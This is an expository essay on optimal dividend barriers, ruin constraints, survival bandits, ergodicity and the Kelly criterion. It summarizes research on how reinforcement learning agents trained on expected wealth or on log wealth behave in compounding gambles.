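A barrier isn't always the best policy. Pablo Azcue and Nora Muler found a claim distribution for which the optimal policy has several bands, so the insurer pays dividends at some levels of surplus and saves at higher ones. Loeffen proved that a barrier is optimal for a broad class of distributions, including the Pareto, and that adding enough random noise to Azcue and Muler's example makes a barrier optimal there too. *When are dividend barriers optimal?* (Miao, 2026) considers claims whose hazard, the likelihood that a claim exceeding a given amount ends just above it, never falls as that amount grows. Exponential claims are the only ones in this class for which a barrier is optimal at every loading, discount rate and time horizon. For any other distribution in the class, Miao constructs a case in which the insurer should immediately pay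 out all of a small surplus but keep part of a larger one. In these cases, premiums barely exceed expected claims, and a small reserve gives too little protection to be worth keeping. Ruin is still certain under a band policy, because the surplus stays below the top band.

### Accepted ruin

The insurer in this problem knows the odds of ruin and accounts for the loss in every decision. Below the barrier, one more unit of reserves adds more than 1 to the expected value of future dividends, because it makes ruin less likely. At the barrier, it adds exactly 1, the same as paying the unit out. The insurer accepts ruin because preventing it would cost the shareholders more than it is worth to them.

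How soon ruin comes depends heavily on the discount rate. Solving Hipp's example for two other rates gives:

| Discount rate | Best barrier | Average time to ruin, starting at the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 9.2 | 380 |
| 0.003 | 18.9 | 51,000 |

At a discount rate of 0.03, a dividend 380 time units away keeps about a thousandth of a percent of its value. If shareholders can earn 3 percent elsewhere at similar risk, the rate measures what waiting costs them, and the insurer has priced a loss that far away correctly. If someone chose the rate for convenience, as designers often choose γ, the insurer has discounted the loss too heavily and set the barrier too low for what the owners want.

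The objective does not include policyholders' losses. If claims are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the claim that ruins the insurer exceeds its remaining funds by 1 unit on average, and the shareholders don't pay this shortfall.

Limited liability of this kind can also make an agent gamble. In an example from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent with a limited budget chooses between a sure gain of 1 and a coin toss that wins or loses 10. If the agent bears the full loss, the toss is worth zero on average, so the sure gain is better. But an agent with a budget of b below 10 can lose only b, so the toss is worth 5 − b/2 to it on average. In a single round, the toss beats the sure gain when b is below 8. If more rounds follow, the agent could lose future gains too, so it should gamble less readily. Anyone who must cover the rest of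 the loss would want the agent to take the sure gain at every budget.

### Adding survival to the objective

Owners who object to certain ruin can cap its probability. Hipp starts the example insurer with reserves of 2 and caps the probability of ruin at 20 percent. Even if the insurer never paid a dividend, that probability would be 18.4 percent. The cap lowers the value of the dividends from 22.12 to 20.15, or about 9 percent. To stay under it, the insurer has to keep raising its barrier without limit, because a bounded surplus would make ruin certain again. In the best policy Hipp found, the first barrier is at about 12.1, and the insurer raises it by about an eighth of a unit after each spell of dividend payments. The best value for barriers that rose steadily with time, whether or not the insurer had paid anything, was only 17.30.

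Hipp describes such constraints as "rather cheap", and the table suggests why. Under the original barrier, ruin usually comes so late that the lost dividends have almost no discounted value. For the same reason, the insurer gives up little by delaying dividends slightly. The cost falls further if the insurer has an effective way to reduce risk. When Hipp let the insurer buy reinsurance, which covers the part of each claim above a threshold, it could keep its ruin probability to 5 percent and still be worth 23.77, more than the original insurer with no cap on its ruin probability.

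Rewarding survival time can delay ruin. *Dividend maximization under consideration of the time value of ruin* (Thonhauser and Albrecher, 2007) adds such a reward to the dividends. With exponential claims and no limit on the rate of payment, the best policy is still to pay out everything above a barrier. In Hipp's example, a reward of 1 per unit of time, equal to the insurer's average profit, raises the barrier from 9.2 to 10.8. The average time to ruin, starting from the barrier, rises from about 380 to about 890. Ruin remains certain for any finite reward because the barrier stays finite.

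A designer can also set a minimum expected survival time and adjust the reward until the insurer meets it. *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint* (Hernández and Junca, 2014) proves that this works for exponential claims when survival time is discounted like the dividends. If the ordinary barrier already satisfies the minimum, the reward is zero. As the minimum rises, so do the reward and the barrier, until the insurer can meet the minimum only by never paying a dividend. No policy can meet a higher minimum. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer with reserves below about 4.2 cannot meet the minimum even if it never pays a dividend.

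Discounting dividends while treating ruin as equally bad whenever it comes also makes an insurer's preferences change with time, so a dividend plan that looks best today may not look best when the payments fall due. Strini and Thonhauser (2021), in *Time-inconsistent view on a dividend problem with penalty*, find this inconsistency when they use separate discount rates for dividends and for a ruin penalty. They look for an equilibrium policy, which the insurer has no reason to abandon later.

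### Minimizing ruin alone

An agent whose only objective is to minimize the probability of ruin may do nothing useful. With this objective, the insurer would never pay a dividend, as Hernández and Junca point out, so its shareholders would receive nothing. A delivery robot would stay in its depot if it could. In the solvency games that Guilmant and colleagues study, a player with a stock of money repeatedly chooses among gambles to minimize the chance of ever going broke. If one action can't lose money, always choosing it is optimal, even if it never earns anything.

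Minimizing the probability of ruin also undervalues profit when the player has to take risks. Suppose action A wins 10 or loses 1 with equal probability, and action B wins 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise loses 1. A earns 4.5 per round on average and B earns 0.5. From a fortune of 1, A brings immediate ruin half the time, while always choosing B leads to ruin only a third of the time. B is the safer choice at every fortune, because A's larger wins barely affect the chance of an early losing streak. With 10 units, the chance of ruin is 0.1 percent for a player who always chooses A and about 0.002 percent for one who always chooses B. A player who minimizes ruin therefore gives up eight ninths of the average gain to reduce the chance of ruin by about 0.1 percentage points.

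The safest strategy can be complicated. Guilmant and colleagues construct a game with losses of up to 3 units and wins of 1 in which the only optimal strategy switches between two actions as the fortune grows, in a pattern that never settles into a repeating cycle. But if some action has a positive expected gain, a player can come as close as desired to the lowest possible risk by using only that action once the fortune is above a high enough threshold.

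In an unfavourable game that the player cannot leave before reaching a target or going broke, the player minimizes the risk of ruin by making as few bets as possible, because each bet is subject to the house's edge. Someone who has 50 units, needs 100 and wins 49 percent of even-money bets has a 12 percent chance of reaching the target by betting one unit at a time, but a 49 percent chance by staking all 50 at once. In a favourable game, small bets are safer. If the player wins 51 percent of bets, single-unit bets reach the target 88 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for one large bet.

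Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a general version of this result. In their strategy of bold play, a gambler with fortune f and a target of 1 stakes the smaller of f and 1 − f, either everything or just enough to reach the target. In even-money bets with a winning chance below one half, no strategy has a higher chance of reaching the target. Schweinsberg's *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* reports that Dubins later showed bold play can fail to be optimal if the winning chance depends on the gambler's fortune, even when it stays below one half. Chen's agent gambled near catastrophe because a win could postpone a discounted loss, but bold play can be optimal without discounting when the gambler has a target and the odds make waiting harmful.

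### Learning the odds on a limited budget

Unlike the gambler and the insurer, a bandit algorithm has to learn its odds by repeatedly choosing among options, called arms, that each pay rewards drawn from an unknown distribution. Standard bandit algorithms explore heavily at first and later exploit what they have learned. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives the algorithm a starting budget, adds each reward to it, and stops the run when the budget reaches zero. This makes early exploration dangerous, because the algorithm has the least information about the arms when its budget is smallest.

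The safest arm may also differ from the one with the highest average reward. In the main experiment, every reward is −1, 0 or 1, and the starting budget is 9. The first arm wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.1. The second wins with probability 0.1 and loses with probability 0.05, for an average of 0.05. The third has a negative average. The gambler's ruin formula gives a ruin probability of (0.4/0.5)⁹, or 13 percent, for always choosing the first arm and (0.05/0.1)⁹, or 0.2 percent, for always choosing the second. An agent that knew these odds would begin with the second arm and switch to the first as its budget grew. At a budget of 50, the first arm's risk of ruin is about 0.001 percent.

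An agent that doesn't know the odds can split its budget equally, abandoning each arm after losing 3 units on it. Ruin then requires all three arms to use up their shares, which happens with probability 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4 percent. Riou and colleagues prove that an algorithm can beat this kind of bound for some sets of arms only by doing worse for others. Not knowing which arm is safe raises the probability of ruin from 0.2 to 6.4 percent.

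When the budget is split among the arms, an unlucky start can make the agent permanently abandon the most profitable one. Riou and colleagues' preferred algorithm therefore gives every arm a new, larger allowance each time the total budget passes another threshold. It behaves cautiously while the budget is small and more like a standard bandit algorithm as the budget grows. The table gives the results over 200 simulated runs of up to 20,000 rounds.

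| Algorithm | Runs ending in ruin | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 30% | 14,030 |
| Upper confidence bound, a standard method | 10% | 18,012 |
| Fixed budget shares | 5.5% | 18,907 |
| Budget shares that grow | 4.5% | 19,106 |

With only 200 runs, the difference between 4.5 and 5.5 percent could easily be chance. But the growing shares earned clearly more total reward, so they avoided much of the loss of reward that comes with caution. Knowing the length of the run also helps. No reward in this setting is below −1, so once the budget exceeds the number of rounds left, ruin is impossible and the agent can explore freely.

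Other designs put the trade-off into the objective or into a running limit. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) combines total reward with an aversion to ruin, and the designer sets the strength of that aversion with one parameter. *SHPRR* (2026) limits how far the agent's total reward may fall behind a baseline. The limit applies after every choice, and a reward above the baseline replenishes the allowance. Because a good arm could keep replenishing the allowance and so permit endless experiments, the method also caps the number of choices. Under such a limit, good results in many runs cannot make up for one disastrous run.

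## Averages over many runs and over one long run

An expected return averages over runs, so a few very good runs can make up for many disastrous ones. An owner with one robot or one stock of money gets only one run, and the average along that run may matter more. The two averages are equal in some processes, but where they differ, an agent that maximizes expected return can lose almost everything in nearly every run.

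### Ergodic rewards and ergodic chains

The ensemble average is the average reward at one moment across many copies of an agent running in parallel, as the number of copies grows without limit. It equals the expected reward. The time average is the average reward of a single copy over a run that grows without limit. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) call a reward process ergodic if the time average equals the ensemble average at every step, with probability 1.

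*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses a coin toss to show that whether changes in wealth are ergodic depends on how a gamble repeats. A player starts with $1, and a fair toss turns it into $1.50 or $0.60. If the gamble repeats additively, each later toss adds 50 cents or takes away 40, however much the player has. The average gain is 5 cents per toss, both across many players and over any one player's long run, so the changes in wealth are ergodic. If the gamble repeats multiplicatively, each toss multiplies the player's current wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. The changes in wealth are then not ergodic, but the changes in the logarithm of wealth are.

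Reinforcement learning researchers more often use "ergodic" to describe a Markov chain. A chain with finitely many states is ergodic if it can get from every state to every other and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. The share of time it spends in each state then approaches a value that doesn't depend on where it starts. If rewards depend only on the state, their time average also settles, and it equals the ensemble average once the effect of the starting state has worn off.

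Rewards can be ergodic when the chain is not. Baumann and colleagues give the example of a process that never leaves its first state and receives a reward of 1 on every step, whichever state that is. The multiplicative coin toss shows the opposite case, non-ergodic rewards with an ergodic chain. The tosses alone form an ergodic chain, but the rewards also depend on the player's wealth, and a chain that includes wealth has infinitely many states and never settles. For this case, Baumann and colleagues instead use a chain that moves at random between a state that pays 1 and a state that pays −1. But its rewards are ergodic by their own definition, because the return per step tends to zero, which is also the expected reward, even though the total return wanders without limit.

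### Ruin and compounding

An absorbing state can break ergodicity even in the additive game. Peters and Gell-Mann let the player's wealth fall below zero, but if the player must stop on going broke, the chance of ever going broke is between 52 and 61 percent, by the reasoning behind Lundberg's bound. A player who goes broke has a time-average gain of zero, and one who never does averages 5 cents per toss. The ensemble average settles at about 2 cents per toss, so it differs from every player's time average.

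On the delivery robot's direct route, the time average is zero because ruin is certain. The ensemble average falls from 89.1 points on the first trip to 33 on the hundredth and keeps falling towards zero, so the two averages converge.

Compounding widens the gap between the averages. The multiplicative coin toss has no absorbing state, because a player who loses 40 percent always has something left. But the ensemble average rises while almost every run declines, so a longer horizon makes the expected sum less representative of what happens to one player.

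### The coin toss in numbers

A player who starts with 100 and stakes everything twice ends with 225, 90, 90 or 36, all equally likely. The average is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. Expected wealth grows by 5 percent per toss, since the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. Over one long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Wealth therefore typically shrinks by about 5 percent per toss, since the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949.

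After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 13,150, but the median player has 0.52 and only 14 percent of players are ahead. After 1,000 tosses, about one player in 7,000 is ahead.

A player who stakes only a fraction F of current wealth on each toss does better. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails by 1 − 0.4F, so the growth rate is

g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

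The slope of the expression inside the last logarithm is 0.1 − 0.4F, which is zero at F = 0.25. The Kelly stake is therefore a quarter of wealth.

| Share of wealth staked | Expected growth per toss | Typical growth per toss | Median wealth after 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | 49,800 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 | 100 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | 0.0000005 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | about 10⁻²¹ |

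Between 50 and 100 percent, every increase in the stake raises expected wealth and makes the typical player poorer.

Populations compound in the same way. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant population that grows by 30 percent in a good year and shrinks by 25 percent in a bad one, with both equally likely. The expected population grows by 2.5 percent a year, but the plants die out, because a good year and a bad year together multiply their number by 0.975. The expected product of the yearly growth factors is therefore zero over an infinite run, even though the expected product over n years goes to infinity as n grows.

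### Why looking ahead doesn't help

In the coin toss, the agent's reward is the change in its wealth. These changes add up to final wealth minus starting wealth, so maximizing the expected sum of rewards means maximizing expected final wealth. From a start of 100, that is

100 × (1 + 0.05F)ᵀ

after T tosses. It is highest at F = 1 whatever T is, as Baumann and colleagues prove.

Backward induction gives the same answer. With one toss left, staking all of a wealth w leaves 0.6w after a loss and 1.5w after a win, an average of 1.05w. At each earlier toss, a loss or a win multiplies the value of the agent's future by the same factors, so with n tosses left, wealth w is worth 1.05ⁿ × w. The delivery robot was cautious because it would lose all its future rewards if it were destroyed. The coin-tossing agent has no such reason for caution, since the value of its future is always proportional to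 its wealth and the odds favour a larger stake.

Discounting doesn't change the choice either. A myopic agent stakes everything to gain an expected 5 percent on the next toss, and so does an agent that knows the odds exactly and doesn't discount future rewards. The second agent assesses the risk correctly and accepts a 99.99 percent chance of finishing behind after 1,000 tosses in exchange for a minute chance of an enormous fortune. Whether an owner should prefer growth to expected wealth is a separate question.

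Average-reward learning, an established alternative to discounting, maximizes the reward per step over an endless run. It doesn't solve the problem because, as Baumann and colleagues point out, it still takes the expected value before letting time grow. In the coin toss, the expected gain per toss then grows without limit for every positive stake, so the criterion gives the same infinite score to staking a quarter and staking everything. Over any fixed number of tosses, staking everything scores highest.

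Expected wealth and expected growth can also rank actions differently in a game that soon ends, where no long-run average is involved. In an example from Baier and colleagues, one action multiplies the agent's product of rewards by 4. The other doubles it, and each doubling has a 2/5 chance of being followed by another. The repeated doubling has the higher expected product, 6 against 4, although 60 percent of its runs end at 2. The certain option has the higher expected number of doublings, 2 against 5/3, and so the higher expected logarithm.

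### What a learner sees

A learning algorithm must estimate the expected return from a finite number of runs. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, studied how well such a sample represents the ensemble. Geometric Brownian motion is a continuous version of the coin toss, in which wealth grows at an average rate μ with random fluctuations of size σ. Expected wealth grows at the rate μ, but a single run grows at μ − σ²/2 in the long run. Peters and Klein chose μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, so expected wealth grows at 5 percent while each run shrinks at 5 percent in the long run.

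Peters and Klein simulated the average wealth of N runs, for N between 1 and 1,024. This average followed the ensemble average at first and then fell below it, later for larger N. Each time N doubled, the gap took only about 2.7 more units of time to become as large as the starting wealth. The number of runs needed to see the ensemble average therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run. They also prove that the average of any fixed number of runs eventually grows, or shrinks, at the single-run rate. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) explains that the largest run in the sample soon dominates the sample's average.

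With a full stake in the 1,000-toss game, about 96 percent of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 690 heads, which make up fewer than one in 10³³ runs. No realistic amount of ordinary sampling would include one, so an algorithm that learns from complete games of this length can't accurately estimate the objective it is meant to maximize.

### The experiment with PPO

Baumann and colleagues trained an agent on the coin toss with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. At each toss the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to bet, and its reward was the change in wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 tosses each, starting each run with a wealth of 100. They then repeated the experiment with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward.

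| Reward in training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

The game and the algorithm were the same in both cases, so the difference comes mainly from the objective, and to a lesser extent from imperfect training. An agent that always staked everything would have had a median of about 10⁻²¹, so the first agent must have held back some of its wealth for at least part of the game. The second agent's policy was profitable, but always staking a quarter of its wealth would have given a median of about 49,800. Some agents with the logarithmic reward also got stuck never betting.

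Because the sample is small, the first agent looks worse even on mean wealth, which it was supposed to maximize. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, a few lucky runs raised the mean to about 48,000, well above the second agent's mean. The agent had learned a fairly good policy by its own objective, even though nearly all of its runs ended in heavy losses.

### Training over repeated rounds

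In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) kept the reward in terms of wealth and changed how many times the agent faced the gamble in each training episode.

Their first game offers a safe action that multiplies wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that either doubles or halves it. An agent that maximizes expected wealth should switch to the safe action once the chance of halving exceeds 53 percent, but one that maximizes long-run growth should switch at 37 percent. If the chance is 45 percent, the risky action raises expected wealth by 32.5 percent per round but typical wealth by only 7 percent, while the safe action raises both by 20 percent.

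Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for 10,000 episodes at each chance of halving. The agents used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Agents that made one decision per episode switched when the chance of halving was near 53 percent. When agents made several decisions in a row and carried their wealth from each to the next, the switching point moved towards 37 percent.

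In the second game, the agent invests a fraction of its wealth, and the investment either triples or falls to a fifth of its value. Maximizing expected wealth means investing nothing if the chance of winning is below 29 percent and everything if it is above. The growth-optimal fraction rises gradually with the chance of winning and is 37.5 percent when that chance is 50 percent. The agent chose one fraction at the start of each episode and kept it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. Its reward was its final wealth minus its starting wealth of 10. For each chance of winning, Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents over 100,000 episodes. With one round per episode, the agents learned nearly all-or-nothing betting. With more rounds, they learned to invest close to the growth-optimal fraction.

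The agents with one round per episode estimated expected wealth well and acted on it, so their failure comes from the objective. The other agents had the same objective, so their success is harder to credit to it. An agent that maximized expected final wealth exactly would invest everything at even odds, whether the episode lasted one round or 20. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate an agent's experience when the rounds repeat. At even odds over 20 rounds, 87 percent of the expected wealth from investing everything comes from runs with at least 18 wins, and only about one run in 5,000 has that many. The agents therefore learned mostly from runs in which large stakes lost money.

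The networks' loss function may also have helped. Verbruggen and colleagues used one that limits the influence of very large errors, which moves an estimate away from the mean and towards the median. Errors are small after one round, so the estimate stays near the mean, but compounding over many rounds makes them large enough to shift it towards the median.

Training over repeated rounds therefore works because the agent estimates its stated objective badly. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know how wealth compounds or change the reward. But an agent that trained on far more episodes, or planned with an exact model of the odds, would return to staking everything. The method also became harder to stabilize when one agent had to learn the right stake for every chance of winning, which took more episodes and longer games.

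### Learning a transformation of the reward

The logarithm works in the coin toss because changes in wealth are proportional to wealth. In most tasks the designer doesn't know how returns change, so Baumann and colleagues estimate a suitable transformation from data:

1. Record the agent's accumulated return after every step of a run.
2. Estimate how large the next change tends to be at each level of return, by fitting a smooth curve to the logarithm of the squared changes.
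3. Construct a function h that rises steeply where changes are small and gently where they are large, so that changes in h have about the same size everywhere.
4. Train the agent with the change in h as its reward.

With a full stake in the coin toss, the typical change is about 45 percent of current wealth, so the slope of h must be inversely proportional to wealth, which makes h a logarithm. Baumann and colleagues learned h from a single run with a full stake, then trained PPO with the learned h. Over 100 runs of 1,000 tosses, the median final wealth was about 17,500 and the mean about 957,000. Both are higher than with the exact logarithm, but results vary between training runs.

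They also tested the idea on two standard control tasks, using REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode. In the first, a cart has to keep a pole upright. They doubled the length of the pole between training and testing, and the transformation improved the return slightly. This task gives 1 point per step until the pole falls, so its rewards are already equal and the theory does not clearly explain the improvement. In the second task, a robot arm has to reach a target. After they lengthened one of its links from 1 to 1.5 units, the standard agent's return was close to the minimum, while the agent with the transformation still performed well. Each comparison used only five runs.

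The method needs a complete record of returns before it can compute any rewards, so it can't be used with algorithms that update after every step. The transformation depends only on the return so far, but in a more complicated task the right one might also depend on the agent's state and policy. The theory also requires the changes to be independent of one another, and making them equal in size doesn't ensure that.

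If the agent can lose everything, a logarithmic reward also brings back the problem of infinite penalties, because the logarithm tends to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.

### Adding a geometric mean

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the expected return in the objective and add a term for growth:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λ × time-average growth rate

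The designer chooses λ between 0, which makes the agent an ordinary reward maximizer, and 1, where only growth counts. If returns compound, the growth rate follows from the geometric mean of the factors by which they change. Sheng and Baumann need an estimate that also works when rewards are negative or don't compound, so they add up the rewards in a window of N steps, take the Nth root of the total's absolute value, and restore its sign. The algorithm mixes this estimate with the ordinary N-step return each time it updates the value of an action.

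The estimate is crude, but it has the right sign for staking everything in the coin toss, which is a losing policy. With N = 2 and a starting wealth of 100, this policy produces total gains of 125, −10, −10 or −64 with equal probability, and their signed square roots average −0.79. The estimate is highest at a stake of about a third, not far from the true optimum of a quarter. An agent trained by this method with λ = 1 also learned to win the game.

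Sheng and Baumann tested the method on a simulated lunar landing with N = 2 and on the pole-balancing task with N = 5. Every positive value of λ they tried gave better results than ordinary multi-step learning in the landing task, and most did in the balancing task. Both the median and the mean return improved.

The root reduces the weight of large losses as well as large gains. With N = 2, a loss of 10,000 counts only ten times as much as a loss of 100, which is the wrong adjustment if the larger loss would ruin the owner. The designer also has to tune λ and N, and the method so far handles only a finite set of actions. Its theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes absorbing states such as ruin.

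## The Kelly growth rule and its critics

In the coin toss that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent, staking everything each time maximized expected wealth but made nearly every player poor, while staking a quarter of one's wealth left most players far ahead. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found the general rule for choosing such stakes in 1956. Economists still disagree about who has reason to follow it.

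### Deriving the stake

Suppose a bet wins with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and pays a profit of b for each unit staked. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of current wealth multiplies it by 1 + bf after a win and by 1 − f after a loss, so the growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

The slope of g is zero where pb / (1 + bf) = q / (1 − f), which gives

f* = p − q/b

If this is negative, the bettor should stake nothing. At even money b is 1, and the Kelly stake is simply p − q.

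For a coin that wins 60 percent of the time at even money, the Kelly stake is 20 percent of wealth. The growth rate is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 2 percent a toss, so typical wealth doubles about every 34 tosses. After ten tosses, the median Kelly bettor has 1.22 times the starting wealth. Staking everything on each toss raises expected wealth by 20 percent a toss, which multiplies it by 6.2 over ten tosses. But a bettor who does this has only a 0.6 percent chance of winning all ten tosses and ending with 1,024 times the starting wealth, and otherwise loses everything.

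### Log wealth as a per-step reward

An agent can follow the Kelly rule by maximizing an ordinary reward, the change in the logarithm of its wealth on each toss, ln Wₜ − ln Wₜ₋₁. Over T tosses, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to ln W_T − ln W₀, which is T times the growth rate achieved. Baumann and colleagues gave their second PPO agent this reward.

When the reward for a toss is the change in log wealth, it depends on the fraction staked and the result, but not on how much wealth the agent has. The best stake is therefore the same at every toss, and a myopic agent stakes 20 percent, just as a far-sighted one does. If the reward were the change in wealth instead, even a far-sighted agent would stake everything. Per-step maximization therefore leads to ruin here only if the designer chooses the wrong quantity to maximize.

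This works if each bet settles before the next one starts and the agent's stake doesn't affect which bets come later. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) cites Nils Hakansson's result that a myopic policy remains optimal for log wealth even when returns in different periods depend on one another.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while bets are still open. The wire is sometimes wrong. If the teams are evenly matched, the odds are even and the wire is right with probability p, the highest possible growth rate, measured in doublings per game, is

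1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

This is also the rate at which the wire transmits information, as Claude Shannon defined it. A wire that is right 60 percent of the time carries 0.029 bits per game, which corresponds to the same 2 percent growth.

Kelly's argument relies on the law of large numbers. As the number of bets grows, the share of wins approaches p, so the growth rate of a gambler's money approaches g(f) with probability 1 if the gambler always stakes f. A gambler who always stakes f* therefore eventually gets ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stays ahead. The logarithm appears because it is additive over repeated bets, and Kelly wrote that the reason had "nothing to do with" the value the gambler places on money.

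The proof assumes independent bets with known probabilities, and Kelly acknowledged its limits. It compares only fixed rules, so it does not show whether a gambler could do better by adjusting the stake to past results. If the game ends after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich. Kelly also gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings add up instead of compounding, so he should maximize expected winnings on each bet.

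In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, Breiman (1961) studied a bettor who plays the same favourable game repeatedly and can adjust each bet in light of past results. The game has finitely many outcomes and fixed odds, and money can be divided without limit. For all but a few games, which a technical condition excludes, Breiman proved that as the target fortune grows, no strategy reaches it sooner on average than the Kelly rule. He also proved that if another strategy's shortfalls in expected growth relative to the Kelly rule add up to infinity, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that strategy's grows without limit. When both the target and the number of rounds are fixed, however, Breiman found strategies more likely than the Kelly rule to reach the target.

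One part of the theory does hold over short runs. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981), in *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, show that the expected ratio of any other strategy's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is at most 1. The chance that another strategy has at least k times the Kelly bettor's wealth at a given moment is therefore at most 1 in k. Staking everything on each toss of the 60 percent coin reaches this limit. The chance of ten straight wins is 1 in 165, and after them the all-in bettor has 165 times the Kelly bettor's wealth.

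The Kelly bettor can take a long time to pull ahead. Against someone who stakes 10 percent on the same coin, the Kelly bettor has about a 70 percent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and a 94 percent chance after 1,000. Reaching 99 percent takes about 2,100 tosses. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a similar conclusion for business ventures and speculative shares, where high risk means that the long run takes a very long time to arrive.

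### Samuelson's objection

Paul Samuelson, one of the most influential economists of the twentieth century, accepted the mathematics and rejected the advice that some investors drew from it. The argument goes as follows:

1. In a long enough sequence of bets, the Kelly bettor almost surely ends with more money than a bettor who uses a different fixed stake.
2. More money gives more utility, so the Kelly bettor almost surely ends with more utility too.
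3. A rational bettor maximizes expected utility, which depends on how good or bad each outcome is as well as on its probability.
4. For many utility functions, the unlikely outcomes carry enough weight to make another stake better, however long the sequence.
5. So almost surely ending ahead does not make the Kelly rule optimal for everyone.

Samuelson granted the first premise. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), which he wrote almost entirely in words of one syllable, opens by conceding that the log maximizer will win "with odds that go to one as N soars". The fourth premise is a mathematical result. *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971) uses utility functions of the form x^γ / γ, where x is final wealth, and finds that the Kelly rule is suboptimal over every horizon and never becomes a good approximation.

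The 60 percent coin shows how this can be true. A bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth (γ = ½) does best by staking 5/13 of wealth, or 38 percent, on every toss. Over 1,000 tosses, a Kelly bettor has a 99.9 percent chance of finishing ahead of this bettor. Yet the 38 percent stake gives this bettor 108 times as much expected utility as the Kelly stake would, because of the remaining 0.1 percent of cases and the lucky runs near them. Doubling the number of tosses makes the Kelly bettor's lead more certain and squares the ratio of expected utilities.

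The objection also applies to cautious bettors. With utility −1/x, the best stake is about 10 percent, half the Kelly stake, because this bettor cares more about the runs that go badly. This utility has an upper bound, so bounding utility from above isn't enough to make the Kelly stake optimal. If utility is also finite at zero wealth, Samuelson finds that the best stake varies with wealth and is usually riskier than the Kelly stake when the bettor is poor and safer when the bettor is rich.

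A defender of the Kelly rule can question whether utility should apply to final wealth. Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, agreed with Samuelson about a bettor who applies the same utility function to final wealth however long the game lasts. If the bettor instead has a fixed utility function for the growth rate achieved, the Kelly rule is optimal in the limit as the game gets longer. Samuelson called maximizing the average compound return an arbitrary criterion. Ziemba, who has used Kelly stakes in futures markets and at racetracks, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but defends the rule as useful for people who want long-run growth.

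The objection does not contradict Kelly's and Breiman's theorems, since neither concerns utility, but it does refute the claim that a long horizon alone makes the Kelly rule right. An owner who values the millionth dollar as much as the first should want an agent that stakes everything. An agent that does so has weighed the risk of ruin correctly and accepted it.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

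The physicist Ole Peters has tried to justify growth maximization without relying on anyone's preferences. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he argues that economic theory went wrong when it adopted the expected value as its basic tool. An expected value averages over all possible outcomes, but a person experiences only one of them, so Peters instead maximizes the time-average growth of wealth. This means maximizing the expected change in log wealth if gains compound, and in wealth itself if they add. The research programme based on this idea is called ergodicity economics.

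On this view, caution comes from circumstances, so the same person should bet differently when gains compound than when they add. This also removes the freedom to choose a utility function. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility in the eighteenth century but also accepted a square-root function. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, which Peters published in 2011, warns that people can use this freedom to justify reckless behaviour. For example, the square-root bettor above chooses a stake that cuts the growth rate from 2 percent a toss to 0.1 percent.

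The best evidence for Peters comes from an experiment by Meder and colleagues, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021). Subjects chose between gambles that added to or subtracted from their wealth, and between gambles that multiplied it. They behaved as if they had roughly linear utility in the first setting and roughly logarithmic utility in the second. Someone with a fixed utility function for wealth would not be expected to change in this way.

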